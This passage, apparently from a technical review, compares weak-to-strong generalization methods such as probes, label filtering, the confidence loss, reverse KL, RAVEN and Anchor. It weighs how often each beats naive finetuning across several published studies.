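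Ordinary weak-to-strong training worked, as the students did better on average than their supervisors. The researchers then had each student relabel the training data and trained a second version of the student on those labels, a procedure they call self-bootstrapping. The second student did worse than the first. The researchers chart the drop but don't state its size. Mixing the supervisor's labels with the student's gave better results than using the student's labels alone, but still didn't beat using only the supervisor's.

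The second student ended up worse than the first, even though the first student's labels were more accurate than the supervisor's. The kind of errors in the labels seems to matter as well as the number. The first student can avoid learning some of the supervisor's errors because it would not make them itself, but a copy of that student is likely to learn the errors the student does make.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to overconfidence and to a lack of diversity in the student's data. They argue that a student that trains on its own answers becomes increasingly certain of them, and that its answers collapse into a narrow range. They point to similar findings from other research on models trained on their own output. Their evidence for overconfidence is that students got some examples wrong that their supervisors had labelled correctly. This shows that students fail to learn some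 correct labels, but they need not have been confident in their wrong answers. Simple copying would also explain much of the drop, since an imperfect copy of the first student loses a little accuracy and has no new information to make up for it.

The form of the labels may explain why relabelling was harmful here and roughly neutral for EleutherAI. EleutherAI trained on probabilities, so a student that was 55% sure of an answer passed that uncertainty on to the next one. The students in the multi-ability study passed on written answers, which don't show how confident the student was. No published experiment appears to have compared the two forms of label directly in this setting.

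Zhou and colleagues used their finding to design a different method, which keeps the supervisor's labels but filters them. They train a reward model to classify whether an example is worth training on, using examples where supervisor and student agree as positives and the student's answers where they disagree as negatives. The student trains first on all the weak labels and then on those the reward model accepts. With the 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor, PGR rose from about 30% under naive finetuning to about 50%. The gain was small for the 7-billion-parameter student, which already did well on most of the tasks. Training only on the accepted labels gave consistently worse results, so the student seems to learn something even from the rejected labels.

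## Do probes and filtering of weak labels beat naive finetuning?

Probes trained only on weak labels have mostly done worse than naive finetuning. Filtering, which removes doubtful weak labels before the student trains, has done better, but its gains vary a lot between tasks. The most consistent gains come from filters trained on true labels from other data, which the naive student doesn't get.

### How a probe might avoid the supervisor's errors

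A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, its activations, for every token (a word or part of a word). If a model can tell true statements from false ones, its activations for the two should differ in some regular way. A probe is trained to detect that difference while the model's own weights stay fixed. Finetuning can adjust billions of weights, enough to learn the supervisor's errors in detail. Because a probe can only use distinctions that the activations already make, it might learn the task without those errors.

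Logistic regression is the most common probe. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. Training minimises:

cross-entropy against the weak labels + λ × sum of the squared weights

The second term, an L2 penalty, keeps the weights small. A larger λ makes the probe rely more on the directions in which the activations vary most, because small weights are enough to separate examples along those directions.

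A nearest-neighbour probe predicts from the labels of the k training examples whose activations are most similar to those of the new example, so it has no weights. If the five nearest weak labels are 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2, their average is 0.7, which is still high despite the one low label. A larger k averages out more isolated mistakes, but if k is the size of the training set, every example gets the same prediction.

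Raising λ or k is a form of regularization, which limits how closely a model can fit its training data. EleutherAI's argument for it is that weak labels fit the supervisor's rules of thumb better than they fit the truth, but the pretrained student may be biased towards the truth from the start. Stronger regularization gives that bias more influence.

The argument fails if the supervisor's errors also follow a pattern in the student's activations. Burns and colleagues tested this on SciQ with activations from a mid-sized model. Their weak supervisors were probes that could use only some of the activations, and their students were probes that could use more, so a student could copy its supervisor exactly. These students barely improved on their supervisors. When students were instead trained on true labels with some flipped at random to match the supervisors' error rate, they became much more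 accurate than their labels.

### What probes recover with true labels

Burns and colleagues also measured how well a logistic regression probe could predict the right answers from the strong model's final activations. They averaged the results over a subset of their NLP tasks.

| Training of the strong model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe on true labels, no finetuning | 72% |
| Finetuning on weak labels, then a probe on true labels | 78% |
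| Finetuning on true labels | 82% |

The ten-point difference between the first and last rows means that a simple weighted sum, even one fitted to perfect labels, can't capture everything the model can learn about these tasks. A probe trained on weak labels did even worse.

The middle row is more surprising because finetuning on flawed labels made the true answers easier to read from the activations, which closed 60% of the gap between the other two methods. The result also clearly beat naive finetuning, so the finetuned student's activations contained more information about the true answers than its own answers showed.

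This is only a diagnostic, because the final probe needs true labels. Burns and colleagues suggest finetuning on weak labels first and then looking for a probe method that doesn't need true labels.

Probes trained on weak labels can outperform their supervisor. Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an old image classifier with 56.6% accuracy, to label images for probes on two newer networks. The probes reached 60.7% and 64.2% accuracy, for PGRs of 58% and 41%. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which trains classifiers to filter text, found that a strong model's probe was better than its weak supervisor at classifying single tokens but consistently worse at classifying whole documents. Neither experiment compared the probes with a student finetuned on the same weak labels.

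### EleutherAI's three uses of probes

EleutherAI did make that comparison, using the same Qwen and Llama models and 21 datasets as in its test of the confidence loss. It trained both kinds of probe on weak labels and on activations from layer 16 of Llama 3 8B's 32 layers, before any finetuning. The nearest-neighbour probe used k = 50, and logistic regression used a penalty of 0.01. The team tried the probes in three ways:

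1. Prediction: the probe answers the test questions itself, with no finetuned student.
2. Relabelling: the probe's predictions replace the weak labels, and the student finetunes on them.
3. Filtering: the student finetunes on the original weak labels, minus the 10% of examples where probe and weak label disagree most.

EleutherAI also tried TopoFilter, an existing method for filtering noisy data. It links examples with similar activations, keeps the largest connected group for each label, and then removes examples that have too few neighbours with the same label. The team adjusted the last step so that the method would remove 10% of the data in total, but on seven datasets the grouping step alone removed more than that.

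All three uses did worse overall than ordinary weak-to-strong training. Probes occasionally beat the finetuned student on single datasets, but they did badly on many others, and EleutherAI cut a few PGRs off its graph because they were so low. The occasional wins are hard to exploit because some are likely due to chance, given several probes and 21 datasets, and someone without true labels could not tell which datasets the probes had won on.

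EleutherAI varied k, the L2 penalty and the layer, and found no combination that was obviously better. The nearest-neighbour probe gradually improved above k = 50 on some datasets but got steadily worse on most. Logistic regression did best with a penalty near 0.01, "when it works at all", and the middle layers were slightly better than early or late ones. If the true answer were usually the most prominent pattern in the activations, stronger regularization should have helped more often. However, these probes used the pretrained model's activations, so they don't directly test the method behind Burns and colleagues' 78%, which used activations after finetuning on weak labels.

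Removing 10% of the data might achieve little because many wrong labels can remain. Suppose the supervisor gets 25% of the labels wrong. If every removed label is wrong, the error rate among the rest falls to 15 out of 90, or about 17%. If only half of the removed labels are wrong, it falls to 20 out of 90, or about 22%. The naive student already ignores some of those errors, so the effect on its accuracy could be smaller still. Filtering will also remove some correct labels that the student would have learned from.

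### Filtering by the supervisor's confidence

Burns and colleagues tested a simpler filter that needs no probe. They trained the student only on the 5% to 20% of examples in each class about which the supervisor was most confident. This did select more accurate labels, because the weak labels were generally well calibrated, meaning that labels with 80% confidence were right about 80% of the time. But on both NLP tasks and chess, the filter helped only when the weak labels were very bad, at around 60% accuracy, and stopped being useful once they reached 70% to 80%.

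The filter discards most of the data and probably keeps the easier examples. Burns and colleagues studied the effect of easy examples separately, using true labels. On NLP tasks, including harder examples generally made the trained model more accurate at a fixed number of examples. On chess, models trained only on easy puzzles did well on average, but on the hardest puzzles they were no better than the same model without finetuning. Cleaner labels may make up for these drawbacks when 40% of the weak labels are wrong, but not when 20% are.

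Guo and Yang used a gentler filter that keeps half of the questions. They asked the supervisor each question several times, reordering the answer options or, for maths problems, having GPT-4o reword the question. They then kept the questions whose answers varied least, as measured by entropy. The filter needs no access to the supervisor's internals, so it could also work with human supervisors.

In one version of the filter, the student trained on as much data as the naive student. This version beat naive finetuning in 14 of the 16 combinations of dataset and model pair, tied in one and lost in one. Most of the gain came from ETHICS, where every naive student had fallen below its supervisor. The filtered students scored 8 to 20 percentage points higher there, enough to overtake the supervisor in three of the four pairs. The gain averaged about one point on the other three datasets.

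The supervisors in those ETHICS experiments were 79% and 89% accurate, at or above the level where Burns and colleagues' filter stopped helping. The form of the labels may explain part of the difference, as it may for relabelling. When labels are probabilities, removing an uncertain one has little effect on training. Guo and Yang's students learned from written answers, where a guess has as much weight as a confident answer. The form of the labels can't be the whole explanation, because Burns and colleagues saw the same limit on chess, where each label was a single move. Their filter was also much stricter and may have discarded too much.

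*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* also filters labels by the supervisor's consistency, and finds that stricter filtering leaves more accurate labels. To avoid losing the difficult questions, it has the newly finetuned student label the discarded questions, filters those labels too, and uses them in a second stage of training.

In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) report the broadest re-test of filtering by confidence. They kept the answers to which the supervisor gave the highest probability, and compared training on those with naive training on the same number of randomly chosen weak labels. The table shows the difference in test accuracy, in percentage points. The last column is for their own filter, a classifier they call a trust function.

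| Task | Model pairs | Confidence filter against naive | Trust function against naive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 8 | −0.3 to +0.4 | +1.0 to +6.2 |
| Competition maths | 4 | −0.5 to +1.1 | +0.6 to +2.4 |
| Chess puzzles | 8 | −0.6 to +9.9 | +2.7 to +8.4 |
| MATH problems, Gemma 3 1B supervising Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | −1.6 | +8.1 |

The confidence filter beat random selection for seven of the eight chess pairs but made almost no difference on multiple-choice questions. The chess supervisors were only 7% and 28% accurate, which fits Burns and colleagues' finding that the filter helps when labels are very bad. But the multiple-choice supervisors were also poor, at 43% and 53%, so bad labels aren't enough for the filter to help. The supervisor's confidence must also predict which of its answers are right.

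The comparison also doesn't account for the training data that filtering discards. The naive students trained on only a random selection of the weak labels. This is a fair way to compare methods of choosing examples, but a student trained on every weak label might have done better than the naive baseline in the table.

### Filters that learn from true labels

The trust function beat naive training in all 21 comparisons. It is a small neural network that uses the supervisor's activations at the end of its answer to estimate the probability that the answer is correct. Uzunoğlu and colleagues train it on questions with known answers, then use it to choose weak labels for the student. EleutherAI's filter also uses activations, but it takes them from the student and is trained on weak labels.

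That second difference probably matters most. For multiple-choice questions, the true labels came from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, and the weak labels came from five other datasets. For chess, the true labels came from other puzzles in the same collection, so the method needed true labels for the task it was meant to teach. A trust function trained on chess was almost useless for multiple-choice questions, with a ROC AUC of 0.56. A supervisor without reliable answers for a similar task couldn't build this filter.

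The multiple-choice results may also be too favourable. The trust function identified correct answers almost perfectly on ARC and OpenBookQA (ROC AUC of at least 0.996), but much less well on SciQ and Social IQa (0.69 to 0.85). Uzunoğlu and colleagues report using about 100,000 MMLU training examples, which matches the size of MMLU's auxiliary training set. That set includes questions from ARC and OpenBookQA, so the trust function may have been trained on the true answers to some of the questions it was later applied to. This wouldn't affect the chess or maths results.

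Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, apply a similar idea to the student. They train a classifier on ARC questions with known answers to predict whether the student can answer a question correctly. Where the classifier gives at least an 80% probability that it can, the student's own answer replaces the weak label. They adjust each remaining weak label slightly, taking 90% of the new label from the old one and 10% from the labels of similar examples.

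Choosing weak labels with a classifier beat naive finetuning by 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points on SciQ, BoolQ and CosmosQA, with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen student and two different supervisors. But part of the gain didn't come from choosing labels. In one variant, Lang and colleagues trained the classifier alongside the student but ignored its predictions and kept all the weak labels. This still gave about a third to three quarters of the improvement, depending on the dataset. Extra training on true ARC labels seems to have helped the student directly.

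Another variant used no true labels and made only the small adjustment towards similar examples. It beat naive finetuning by 1.8 points on SciQ and 1.4 on BoolQ, and matched it on CosmosQA. This adjustment is much milder than the nearest-neighbour relabelling that failed for EleutherAI, where the probe's prediction completely replaced the weak label. The results justify testing light relabelling more widely, but one model pair and three datasets are too few to show a reliable gain.

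### Other techniques that gave no consistent gain

Burns and colleagues' appendix lists several more attempts to improve on naive finetuning:

- Training a linear probe first and then finetuning the whole model, to protect what the model learned in pretraining, gave no improvement.
- Stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) gave no significant improvement. Neither did LoRA.
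- The team had the student rephrase each question and added a loss that rewarded it for answering both versions alike. This didn't help on the NLP datasets they tried.
- A loss function designed for noisy labels was no better than cross-entropy. Adding random noise to the weak labels made the student copy them less closely but did not make it more accurate in the end.
- Averaging the model's weights over the course of training did not help.

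The researchers call these experiments preliminary and say they did not tune each method optimally, so some might work with more effort. They also say their students were already poor at copying the supervisor's errors, so methods that restrain copying had little to correct. These methods could matter more for a student that imitates its supervisor easily.

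## How do newer and older methods compare in later papers?

Researchers who propose a new weak-to-strong method usually run older ones as baselines. These runs re-test the older methods on more models and tasks than the studies designed as re-tests do. Most older methods beat naive finetuning in some of these runs and did worse in others. Reverse KL, a loss from 2025, is the only older method here that beat it in every comparison run by a different research group, by about one percentage point on average.

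The figures come from four studies. Jeon and colleagues compared methods on data that differed from the supervisors' training data. Lang and colleagues compared five older losses with their own method, which replaces some weak labels with the student's answers. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary losses with reversed ones in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on one preference dataset and tested them on others.

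| Study | Tasks | Supervisors and students | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeon and colleagues | Wildlife photos, tissue slides, satellite images, ImageNet | AlexNet supervising DINO ViT-B/8 | 10 |
| Jeon and colleagues | Product reviews, medical exam questions | Qwen2.5 0.5B supervising Qwen2.5 7B and 14B and Meditron 7B and 70B; Llama 3.2 1B supervising Llama 3.1 8B | 3 |
| Lang and colleagues | SciQ, BoolQ, CosmosQA as yes-or-no questions | GPT-2 and Qwen 1.8B supervising Qwen 14B | Not stated |
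| Yao and colleagues | Harmlessness and helpfulness preferences | Six pairs from the GPT-2 family, plus pairs of Pythia models from 70 million to 1 billion parameters | 3 |
| Le and colleagues | Three helpfulness and three harmlessness preference datasets | Llama 3.2 1B supervising Llama 3.1 8B; Qwen3 1.7B supervising Qwen3 8B | 3 |

### How the newer losses work

The adaptive confidence loss, which other researchers proposed in 2024 for image models, is a variant of the auxiliary confidence loss. The original loss gives the student's own answer the same weight α on every example. The adaptive version sets α for each example according to how far the soft label and the rounded answer differ.

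Reverse KL changes how the loss measures the distance between student and supervisor. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and the result depends on which of the two comes first. For a yes-or-no task, let q be the weak label and p the student's prediction, both as probabilities of "yes":

forward KL = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

reverse KL = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

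Training with forward KL is the same as naive finetuning with cross-entropy, because the two losses differ only by a term that depends on the fixed weak labels. Yao and colleagues argue that forward KL makes the student match the supervisor's whole prediction, including unreliable low probabilities, while reverse KL lets it focus on the answers the supervisor is confident about.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the weak label gives one of them a probability of 0.4 while the student gives it 0.8. The gradient pushes the student's raw output down with a strength of 0.40 under forward KL and 0.29 under reverse KL. If the student predicts 0.95 instead, the push grows to 0.55 under forward KL and shrinks to 0.16 under reverse KL. A contrary weak label therefore moves a confident student less under reverse KL. But both losses are lowest when the student's prediction equals the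 weak label, so a student trained long enough to fit every label would copy its supervisor under either loss.

Reverse cross-entropy equals reverse KL plus the entropy of the student's prediction, so it rewards confidence, as the confidence loss does. But reverse cross-entropy is lowest when the student is certain of the answer the supervisor favours, whereas the confidence loss rewards certainty in the student's own answer. A third option, the Jensen–Shannon loss, treats the two models symmetrically by averaging the KL divergences of their predictions, p and q, from the midpoint of the two.

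### Results against naive finetuning

Each cell in the next table gives the number of comparisons in which a method scored higher than naive finetuning, followed by its worst and best differences in percentage points of accuracy. An asterisk marks the method the study itself proposed. Yao and colleagues are missing because they published their accuracies as charts.

| Method | Images, Jeon and colleagues (4) | Text, Jeon and colleagues (7) | Yes-or-no questions, Lang and colleagues (6) | Same preference dataset, Le and colleagues (12) | Other preference datasets, Le and colleagues (24) |
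|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence loss | 3; −0.9 to +1.4 | 1; −0.6 to +0.3 | 4; −3.7 to +4.3 | 6; −3.8 to +1.3 | 9; −3.8 to +6.6 |
| Adaptive confidence loss | 3; −0.1 to +1.1 | 0; −0.8 to −0.2 | 2; −4.2 to +1.5 | | |
| Product of the two predictions | | | 5; −4.9 to +3.7 | | |
| Reverse KL | | | 6; +0.4 to +2.1 | | |
| Jensen–Shannon loss | | | 4; −0.1 to +2.5 | | |
| Bootstrapping | 3; −1.1 to +3.0 | 1; −1.0 to +0.1 | | | |
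| Average of three supervisors | 4; +0.3 to +4.4 | 1; −1.5 to +0.1 | | | |
| Bayesian combination | 3; −16.9 to +3.1 | 0; −11.9 to −1.3 | | | |
| Co-supervised learning | 4; +1.8 to +3.0 | 2; −2.4 to +1.4 | | | |
| RAVEN, three supervisors* | 4; +1.1 to +6.0 | 7; +0.2 to +2.5 | | | |
| Selective training* | | | 6; +2.5 to +5.4 | | |
| SEAM | | | | 2; −17.4 to +3.0 | 9; −12.3 to +8.5 |
| Anchor* | | | | 11; 0.0 to +3.4 | 17; −2.6 to +6.7 |

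### The confidence loss and its relatives

The confidence loss helped on images and mostly hurt on text in the experiments by Jeon and colleagues. In their tests with other model pairs, the loss beat naive finetuning on average PGR for all four image pairs and none of the four text pairs.

The confidence loss gave different results with different supervisors, even on a single image dataset. On the wildlife photos, it gained 1.2 points when the supervisors were AlexNets that differed only in their random seeds, and 1.9 points when each AlexNet had trained on photos from different camera locations. It lost 3.7 points when the supervisors had three different designs (AlexNet, ResNet18 and SqueezeNet). Both gains are smaller than the variation between runs on this dataset, which was about two points.

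Two of the studies also tested the confidence loss on pairs with much wider gaps than EleutherAI's, whose student had 16 times as many parameters as its supervisor. Qwen 14B has more than 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2, and Meditron 70B, a medical language model, has 140 times as many as Qwen2.5 0.5B. By EleutherAI's rule, both gaps are about four orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. With GPT-2 supervising Qwen 14B, the confidence loss gained 4.3 points on SciQ and 1.4 on CosmosQA but lost 3.7 on BoolQ. The average gain over the three datasets was slightly higher with the larger Qwen 1.8B as supervisor. With Meditron 70B as the student, the confidence loss made no difference on medical questions. The benefit therefore doesn't clearly grow with the gap over this range, which still ends about three orders of magnitude short of the gap in OpenAI's headline result.

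The adaptive confidence loss, which was designed for images, did not transfer well to text. It kept small gains on three of the four image datasets, but on text it did worse than naive finetuning in all seven comparisons by Jeon and colleagues and, independently, in four of the six by Lang and colleagues. With GPT-2 as supervisor, it lowered scores by 3.1 to 4.2 points on every dataset.

Reverse KL has the most consistent record. Yao and colleagues trained every model for one pass over 4,000 weakly labelled preference pairs. Reverse KL beat forward KL in all 12 of their comparisons with GPT-2 models, and reverse cross-entropy matched or beat ordinary cross-entropy in 10 of 12. They report similar trends for the Pythia models. On the harmlessness data, combining the confidence term with reverse cross-entropy consistently worked better than combining it with ordinary cross-entropy.

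When Lang and colleagues ran reverse KL as a baseline, it beat naive finetuning on all three datasets with both supervisors. They used a much larger student than Yao and colleagues did and a different kind of task, so their results test whether the method's gains hold in a new setting. The gains were modest, averaging 1.1 percentage points of accuracy and only about half a point on SciQ. The confidence loss gained nearly as much on average (0.8 points), but its results ranged from large gains to large losses.

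Chance could still explain some of this. A loss with no real effect would win six out of six independent comparisons about once in 64 tries. Lang and colleagues ran five older losses, so the chance that at least one would do so by luck is about 8%. Luck is less likely because Yao and colleagues had already singled out reverse KL in an earlier result. But the six comparisons share one student and three datasets, and a different random seed might have changed several of them.

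The ranking of the other losses looks close to random. Five different losses came second to selective training across the six combinations of supervisor and dataset. With GPT-2 as supervisor, the confidence loss was second on SciQ and reverse KL was second on BoolQ and CosmosQA. With Qwen 1.8B, the adaptive loss was second on SciQ, the Jensen–Shannon loss on BoolQ and the product loss on CosmosQA.

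Selective training came first in all six comparisons, helped by true labels from another dataset. It relies on a classifier that predicts whether the student knows the answer. Lang and colleagues trained this classifier only on ARC science questions and tested it on other datasets. Its ROC AUC was 0.89 on SciQ and about 0.8 on BoolQ and CosmosQA, but only 0.64 on Winogrande, a commonsense test, and 0.48 on the maths problems of GSM8K, slightly worse than guessing. The classifier works well on all three datasets in the main comparison, so the gains there are little evidence of how selective training would perform on subjects far from the classifier's training data.

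### Methods that combine several supervisors

Jeon and colleagues propose RAVEN, which trains the student on a weighted mix of several supervisors' labels and learns the weights along the way:

target = θ₁ × label from supervisor 1 + θ₂ × label from supervisor 2 + θ₃ × label from supervisor 3

loss = cross-entropy between the student's prediction and the target

The supervisor weights θ start equal and always add up to 1. Training alternates between updating the student and updating the weights. With the student held fixed, shifting weight to the supervisor whose labels best match the student's predictions reduces the loss fastest. If the student were untrained, that would be whichever supervisor resembled its initial guesses, so RAVEN begins with a warm-up that keeps the weights equal and trains the student only on examples where all the supervisors agree.

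Plain averaging, with the weights fixed at one third, raised average accuracy on the three shifted image datasets by about three points over naive finetuning. RAVEN's warm-up and learned weights together added another two. RAVEN averaged 52.0%, about the same as the 51.7% for a student trained only on the best single supervisor, which the researchers picked using true labels.

That fits the image results, where supervisors that differed only in their random seeds varied greatly in accuracy on unfamiliar images, but it fits the text results less well. On product reviews from unfamiliar reviewers, RAVEN gained about 2.5 points for two model pairs, although the supervisors' accuracies varied by less than a tenth of a point between runs and averaging the supervisors did not help. The warm-up on agreed examples may matter more for text, since it filters for reliable labels. Jeon and colleagues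 tested RAVEN's parts separately only on images, so the source of the text gain is unknown.

RAVEN's headline advantage of 55% over the best other method on images is a relative increase in PGR, from 10.4% to 16.1%. In accuracy, the advantage is about two percentage points. PGR is especially misleading on the medical questions with the 7-billion-parameter student, because the supervisor's accuracy (25.7%) was so close to the ceiling (27.6%). Methods whose accuracies were within two points of each other had PGRs from −53% to +43%.

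The other methods for combining supervisors rarely beat naive finetuning in the text comparisons. Co-supervised learning trains specialist supervisors on different parts of the data, such as photos from particular locations, and gives the student the label that agrees best with its current prediction. It was the best method on ImageNet, but it beat naive finetuning in only two of seven text comparisons, once by a hundredth of a point. The Bayesian method, which builds an estimate of uncertainty into the loss, did worse than naive finetuning in every text comparison and by almost 17 points on ImageNet, where it scored well below its own supervisors. Jeon and colleagues re-implemented this method, so their version may contain a fault. In a separate test on text generation, where GPT-4o judged which responses were more harmless or human-like, the Bayesian method did slightly better than naive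 training on all three tasks.

Bootstrapping gained between 0.3 and 3.0 points on the shifted image datasets and lost 1.1 on ImageNet. On text it had almost no effect or made results slightly worse. The text chains started with a model of 0.5 or 1 billion parameters and went through an intermediate model of 3 billion. Unlike in the chess chain by Burns and colleagues, the intermediate model relabelled the same examples it had trained on.

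### Reward models on unfamiliar preference data

Test sets usually come from the same source as the training data, but Le and colleagues also tested weak-to-strong reward models on data from other sources. They trained the supervisor and the student on one preference dataset in the standard way, then tested the student on held-out pairs from that dataset and, without further training, on the other two preference datasets.

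The helpfulness datasets are Anthropic Helpful, HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback, and the harmlessness datasets are Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL. Besides their prompts, they differ in response length and in the source of their preferences. Preferred responses average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. People compared the responses in some of the datasets, while UltraFeedback's preferences come from GPT-4's ratings.

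Accuracy can drop sharply on a new dataset. A Llama student trained with naive finetuning on HelpSteer3 got 75.7% of held-out HelpSteer3 pairs right, but only 54.4% of pairs from Anthropic Helpful, where guessing gives 50%. Le and colleagues call this hidden brittleness, which a test on the original dataset cannot reveal.

Most of the shortfall on unfamiliar datasets doesn't come from the weak labels. Even the Llama ceiling model, trained on true HelpSteer3 labels, scored only 61.0% on Anthropic Helpful. Le and colleagues compared students with models trained on true labels from the dataset used for testing. Naive students fell short by 6.4 points on average, and models trained on true labels from the original dataset fell short by 5.2, so weak supervision accounts for only about 1.2 points. Weak-to-strong generalization mostly held up on unfamiliar datasets, where naive students outscored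 their supervisors in 22 of 24 tests.

The effect of an added technique is much less stable. The confidence loss lowered the HelpSteer3-trained Llama student's score by 3.8 points on HelpSteer3 but raised it by 6.6 points on Anthropic Helpful. For the Qwen student trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, it raised the score by 0.4 points on that dataset and lowered it by 0.3 and 1.7 points on the other two. Across the 24 moves between datasets, its effect had the same sign on the old and new datasets only 13 times, compared with the 12 expected by chance, so its effect on one preference dataset was almost no help in predicting whether it would improve results on another.

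SEAM, another baseline, has the strong model write out reasons based on a set of principles and the weak model choose the final label. It did worse than naive finetuning on ten of the twelve original datasets, by up to 17 points, but better on nine of the 24 unfamiliar ones.

Le and colleagues propose a technique called Anchor to keep the student closer to its pretrained state:

loss = cross-entropy against the weak labels + λ × squared distance between the activations of the student and of a frozen copy

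The frozen copy is the strong model before finetuning. The distance is measured at the final layer and averaged over only the tokens of the two responses. The idea is that pretraining has taught the model features that are useful for judging responses in general, and that training on one dataset replaces them with features specific to that dataset. The extra pass through the frozen copy adds about 14% to training time.

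Anchor beat naive finetuning on eleven of the twelve original datasets and tied on the other. On unfamiliar datasets, it did better in 17 of 24 comparisons, with an average gain of 0.9 points. (A few of Anchor's scores differ between the published tables, and using the other table gives 18 wins.) On the hardest shift for the Qwen pair, training on HelpSteer3 and testing on Anthropic Helpful, the Anchor student scored 2.6 points below both its supervisor and the naive student.

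Le and colleagues tuned λ on one setting, the Llama pair trained on HelpSteer3, and used that value for everything else. This is better practice than tuning it for every comparison, and it makes the remaining results a kind of held-out test. The tuning setting also produced the largest gain on an unfamiliar dataset. Without it, the average gain on unfamiliar datasets falls from 0.9 to 0.6 points. The best λ was the smallest of the three they tried, so an even weaker anchor might do better.

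Simpler restraints on training gave inconsistent results. With the Llama student trained on HelpSteer3, stopping early, shrinking the LoRA adjustment and penalising changes to the weights all beat naive finetuning on both unfamiliar datasets. With the Qwen student trained on the same data, stopping early and shrinking the LoRA adjustment did worse than naive finetuning on all three datasets. A researcher who tested only the Llama pair might have published either method as an improvement.

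### Which methods win outside their own paper?

In the three studies in the results table, the researchers' own methods beat naive finetuning more often than the methods they ran as baselines did. RAVEN, selective training and Anchor together beat it in 45 of 53 comparisons, and the baseline methods beat it in 72 of 168.

The newer methods may be better, but two other explanations are hard to rule out. Researchers tend to publish a method after it has worked on their own tasks, which the developers of the baselines didn't choose. They also tend to spend more effort tuning their own method. Jeon and colleagues were more careful than most, since they tuned the baselines too. But RAVEN has two settings that naive finetuning lacks, the learning rate for the weights and the length of the warm-up. On text, their search covered 36 combinations for RAVEN, and the same ranges would give naive finetuning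 only six. They picked the best combination by validation loss rather than test accuracy, which reduces RAVEN's advantage but doesn't remove it. Le and colleagues describe a search over λ for Anchor and none for the baselines, and Lang and colleagues trained their models with the default settings of OpenAI's public code.

The confidence loss is the only method that outside researchers have tested many times. It beat naive finetuning in about half of 86 comparisons, which come from the three studies in the table, EleutherAI's datasets, and the two preference datasets in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*. Many of these comparisons share students, so the count is rough, but it shows no sign of a general benefit at the sizes tested.

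Reverse KL is the best supported of the other methods, having won in two groups' experiments on different tasks. None of these studies tested it on images or on data unlike the supervisor's. The students in its first experiments were small. Yao and colleagues also caution that the loss could amplify errors if the supervisor is confidently wrong.

None of these studies independently re-tests RAVEN, selective training or Anchor, so the larger gains reported for these methods come only from their designers. The studies also share little data, which makes direct comparison difficult. Three use Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness preferences, but Jeon and colleagues train a chatbot on them and have GPT-4o judge its responses, while Yao and colleagues and Le and colleagues train reward models of very different sizes and measure their accuracy. Apart from naive finetuning, the confidence loss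 is the only method that all four studies ran. Yao and colleagues tested it only with GPT-2 models on the harmlessness data and report a modest improvement.

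## Why does a gain appear in one setup and not in another?

Researchers have measured several things that could explain why a technique beats naive finetuning in one setup and does worse in another. They include how much the student copies its supervisor's errors, how easily training draws out what the student already knows, and which kinds of examples are in the training data. Theorists have also analysed simplified versions of the problem. Most of this work is about how well naive finetuning does, so its implications for the added techniques are usually inferred. None of it yet provides a reliable way to predict, without true labels, where a technique will help.

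### Copying the supervisor's errors

Burns and colleagues point out that naive finetuning on unlimited data should make the student a perfect copy of its supervisor. In practice, students train on limited data for a few epochs (passes through the data) and don't become perfect copies.

On reward modelling, students' accuracy on the true labels typically rose throughout training when supervisor and student were close in size. When the gap was large, accuracy often rose at first and then fell well before the end of the first epoch. A student sees each example only once in its first epoch, so the fall probably comes from learning general patterns in the supervisor's errors rather than from seeing the same examples repeatedly, as in ordinary overfitting.

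A technique that works by preventing overfitting can gain no more than the student would otherwise lose by overfitting. On NLP tasks with a large gap between supervisor and student, stopping at the best true-label score gave naive students about 15 points more PGR than stopping according to the weak labels. For students trained with the confidence loss, it gave only about 5 points more, apparently because the loss had already prevented most of the overfitting. Both figures may be slightly too high, because the best of many noisy scores is partly luck.

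The confidence loss may have done so little for EleutherAI's closely matched pair because the naive student didn't overfit, so its accuracy never fell during training and the loss had no fall to prevent. But this can't be the whole explanation, since the loss also gave mixed results when GPT-2 supervised Qwen 14B, a pair with a much wider gap. Measuring how far the naive student's accuracy falls on each dataset would show whether overfitting accounts for the mixed results, but no published comparison of the loss on open models appears to include that measurement.

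Agreement, the share of test examples on which student and supervisor give the same answer, measures copying more directly. Burns and colleagues found high agreement with naive finetuning on all three kinds of task, often well above the supervisor's accuracy. Suppose a supervisor is 70% accurate and its student agrees with it on 80% of examples. Even if the student matches every correct answer, the other 10 points of agreement must be on wrong answers, so the student has copied at least a third of the supervisor's mistakes.

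Larger students copied fewer of their weak supervisor's mistakes than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to fit the labels and trained without early stopping. Burns and colleagues suggest that it is hard to fit a pretrained model to a smaller model's errors with limited data. Other researchers had already found it surprisingly hard to make one network reproduce another's predictions.

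When the gap is large, larger students copy fewer of the supervisor's errors but overfit more. This may be because a small student copies many errors from the start, so its accuracy doesn't peak early and then fall. A large student may begin with mostly its own answers and pick up the supervisor's errors later. Each copied error also tends to lower a large student's accuracy more, since it is more likely to replace a correct answer.

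Copying explains much less on reward modelling. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap without early stopping, and stopping at the best true-label score added only about 5 points of PGR, so even perfect protection against overfitting would have left most of the gap unrecovered.

### What the student already knows

A task is salient to a model if the model already represents it clearly in its activations. Burns and colleagues propose that weak supervision works better on salient tasks, though they leave a good definition of salience as an open question. They tested this mainly in reward modelling, where extra training on response text raised PGR by about 10 to 20 points. Combining this training with stopping at the best true-label score brought PGR to about 30–40%, close to the results on NLP tasks and chess.

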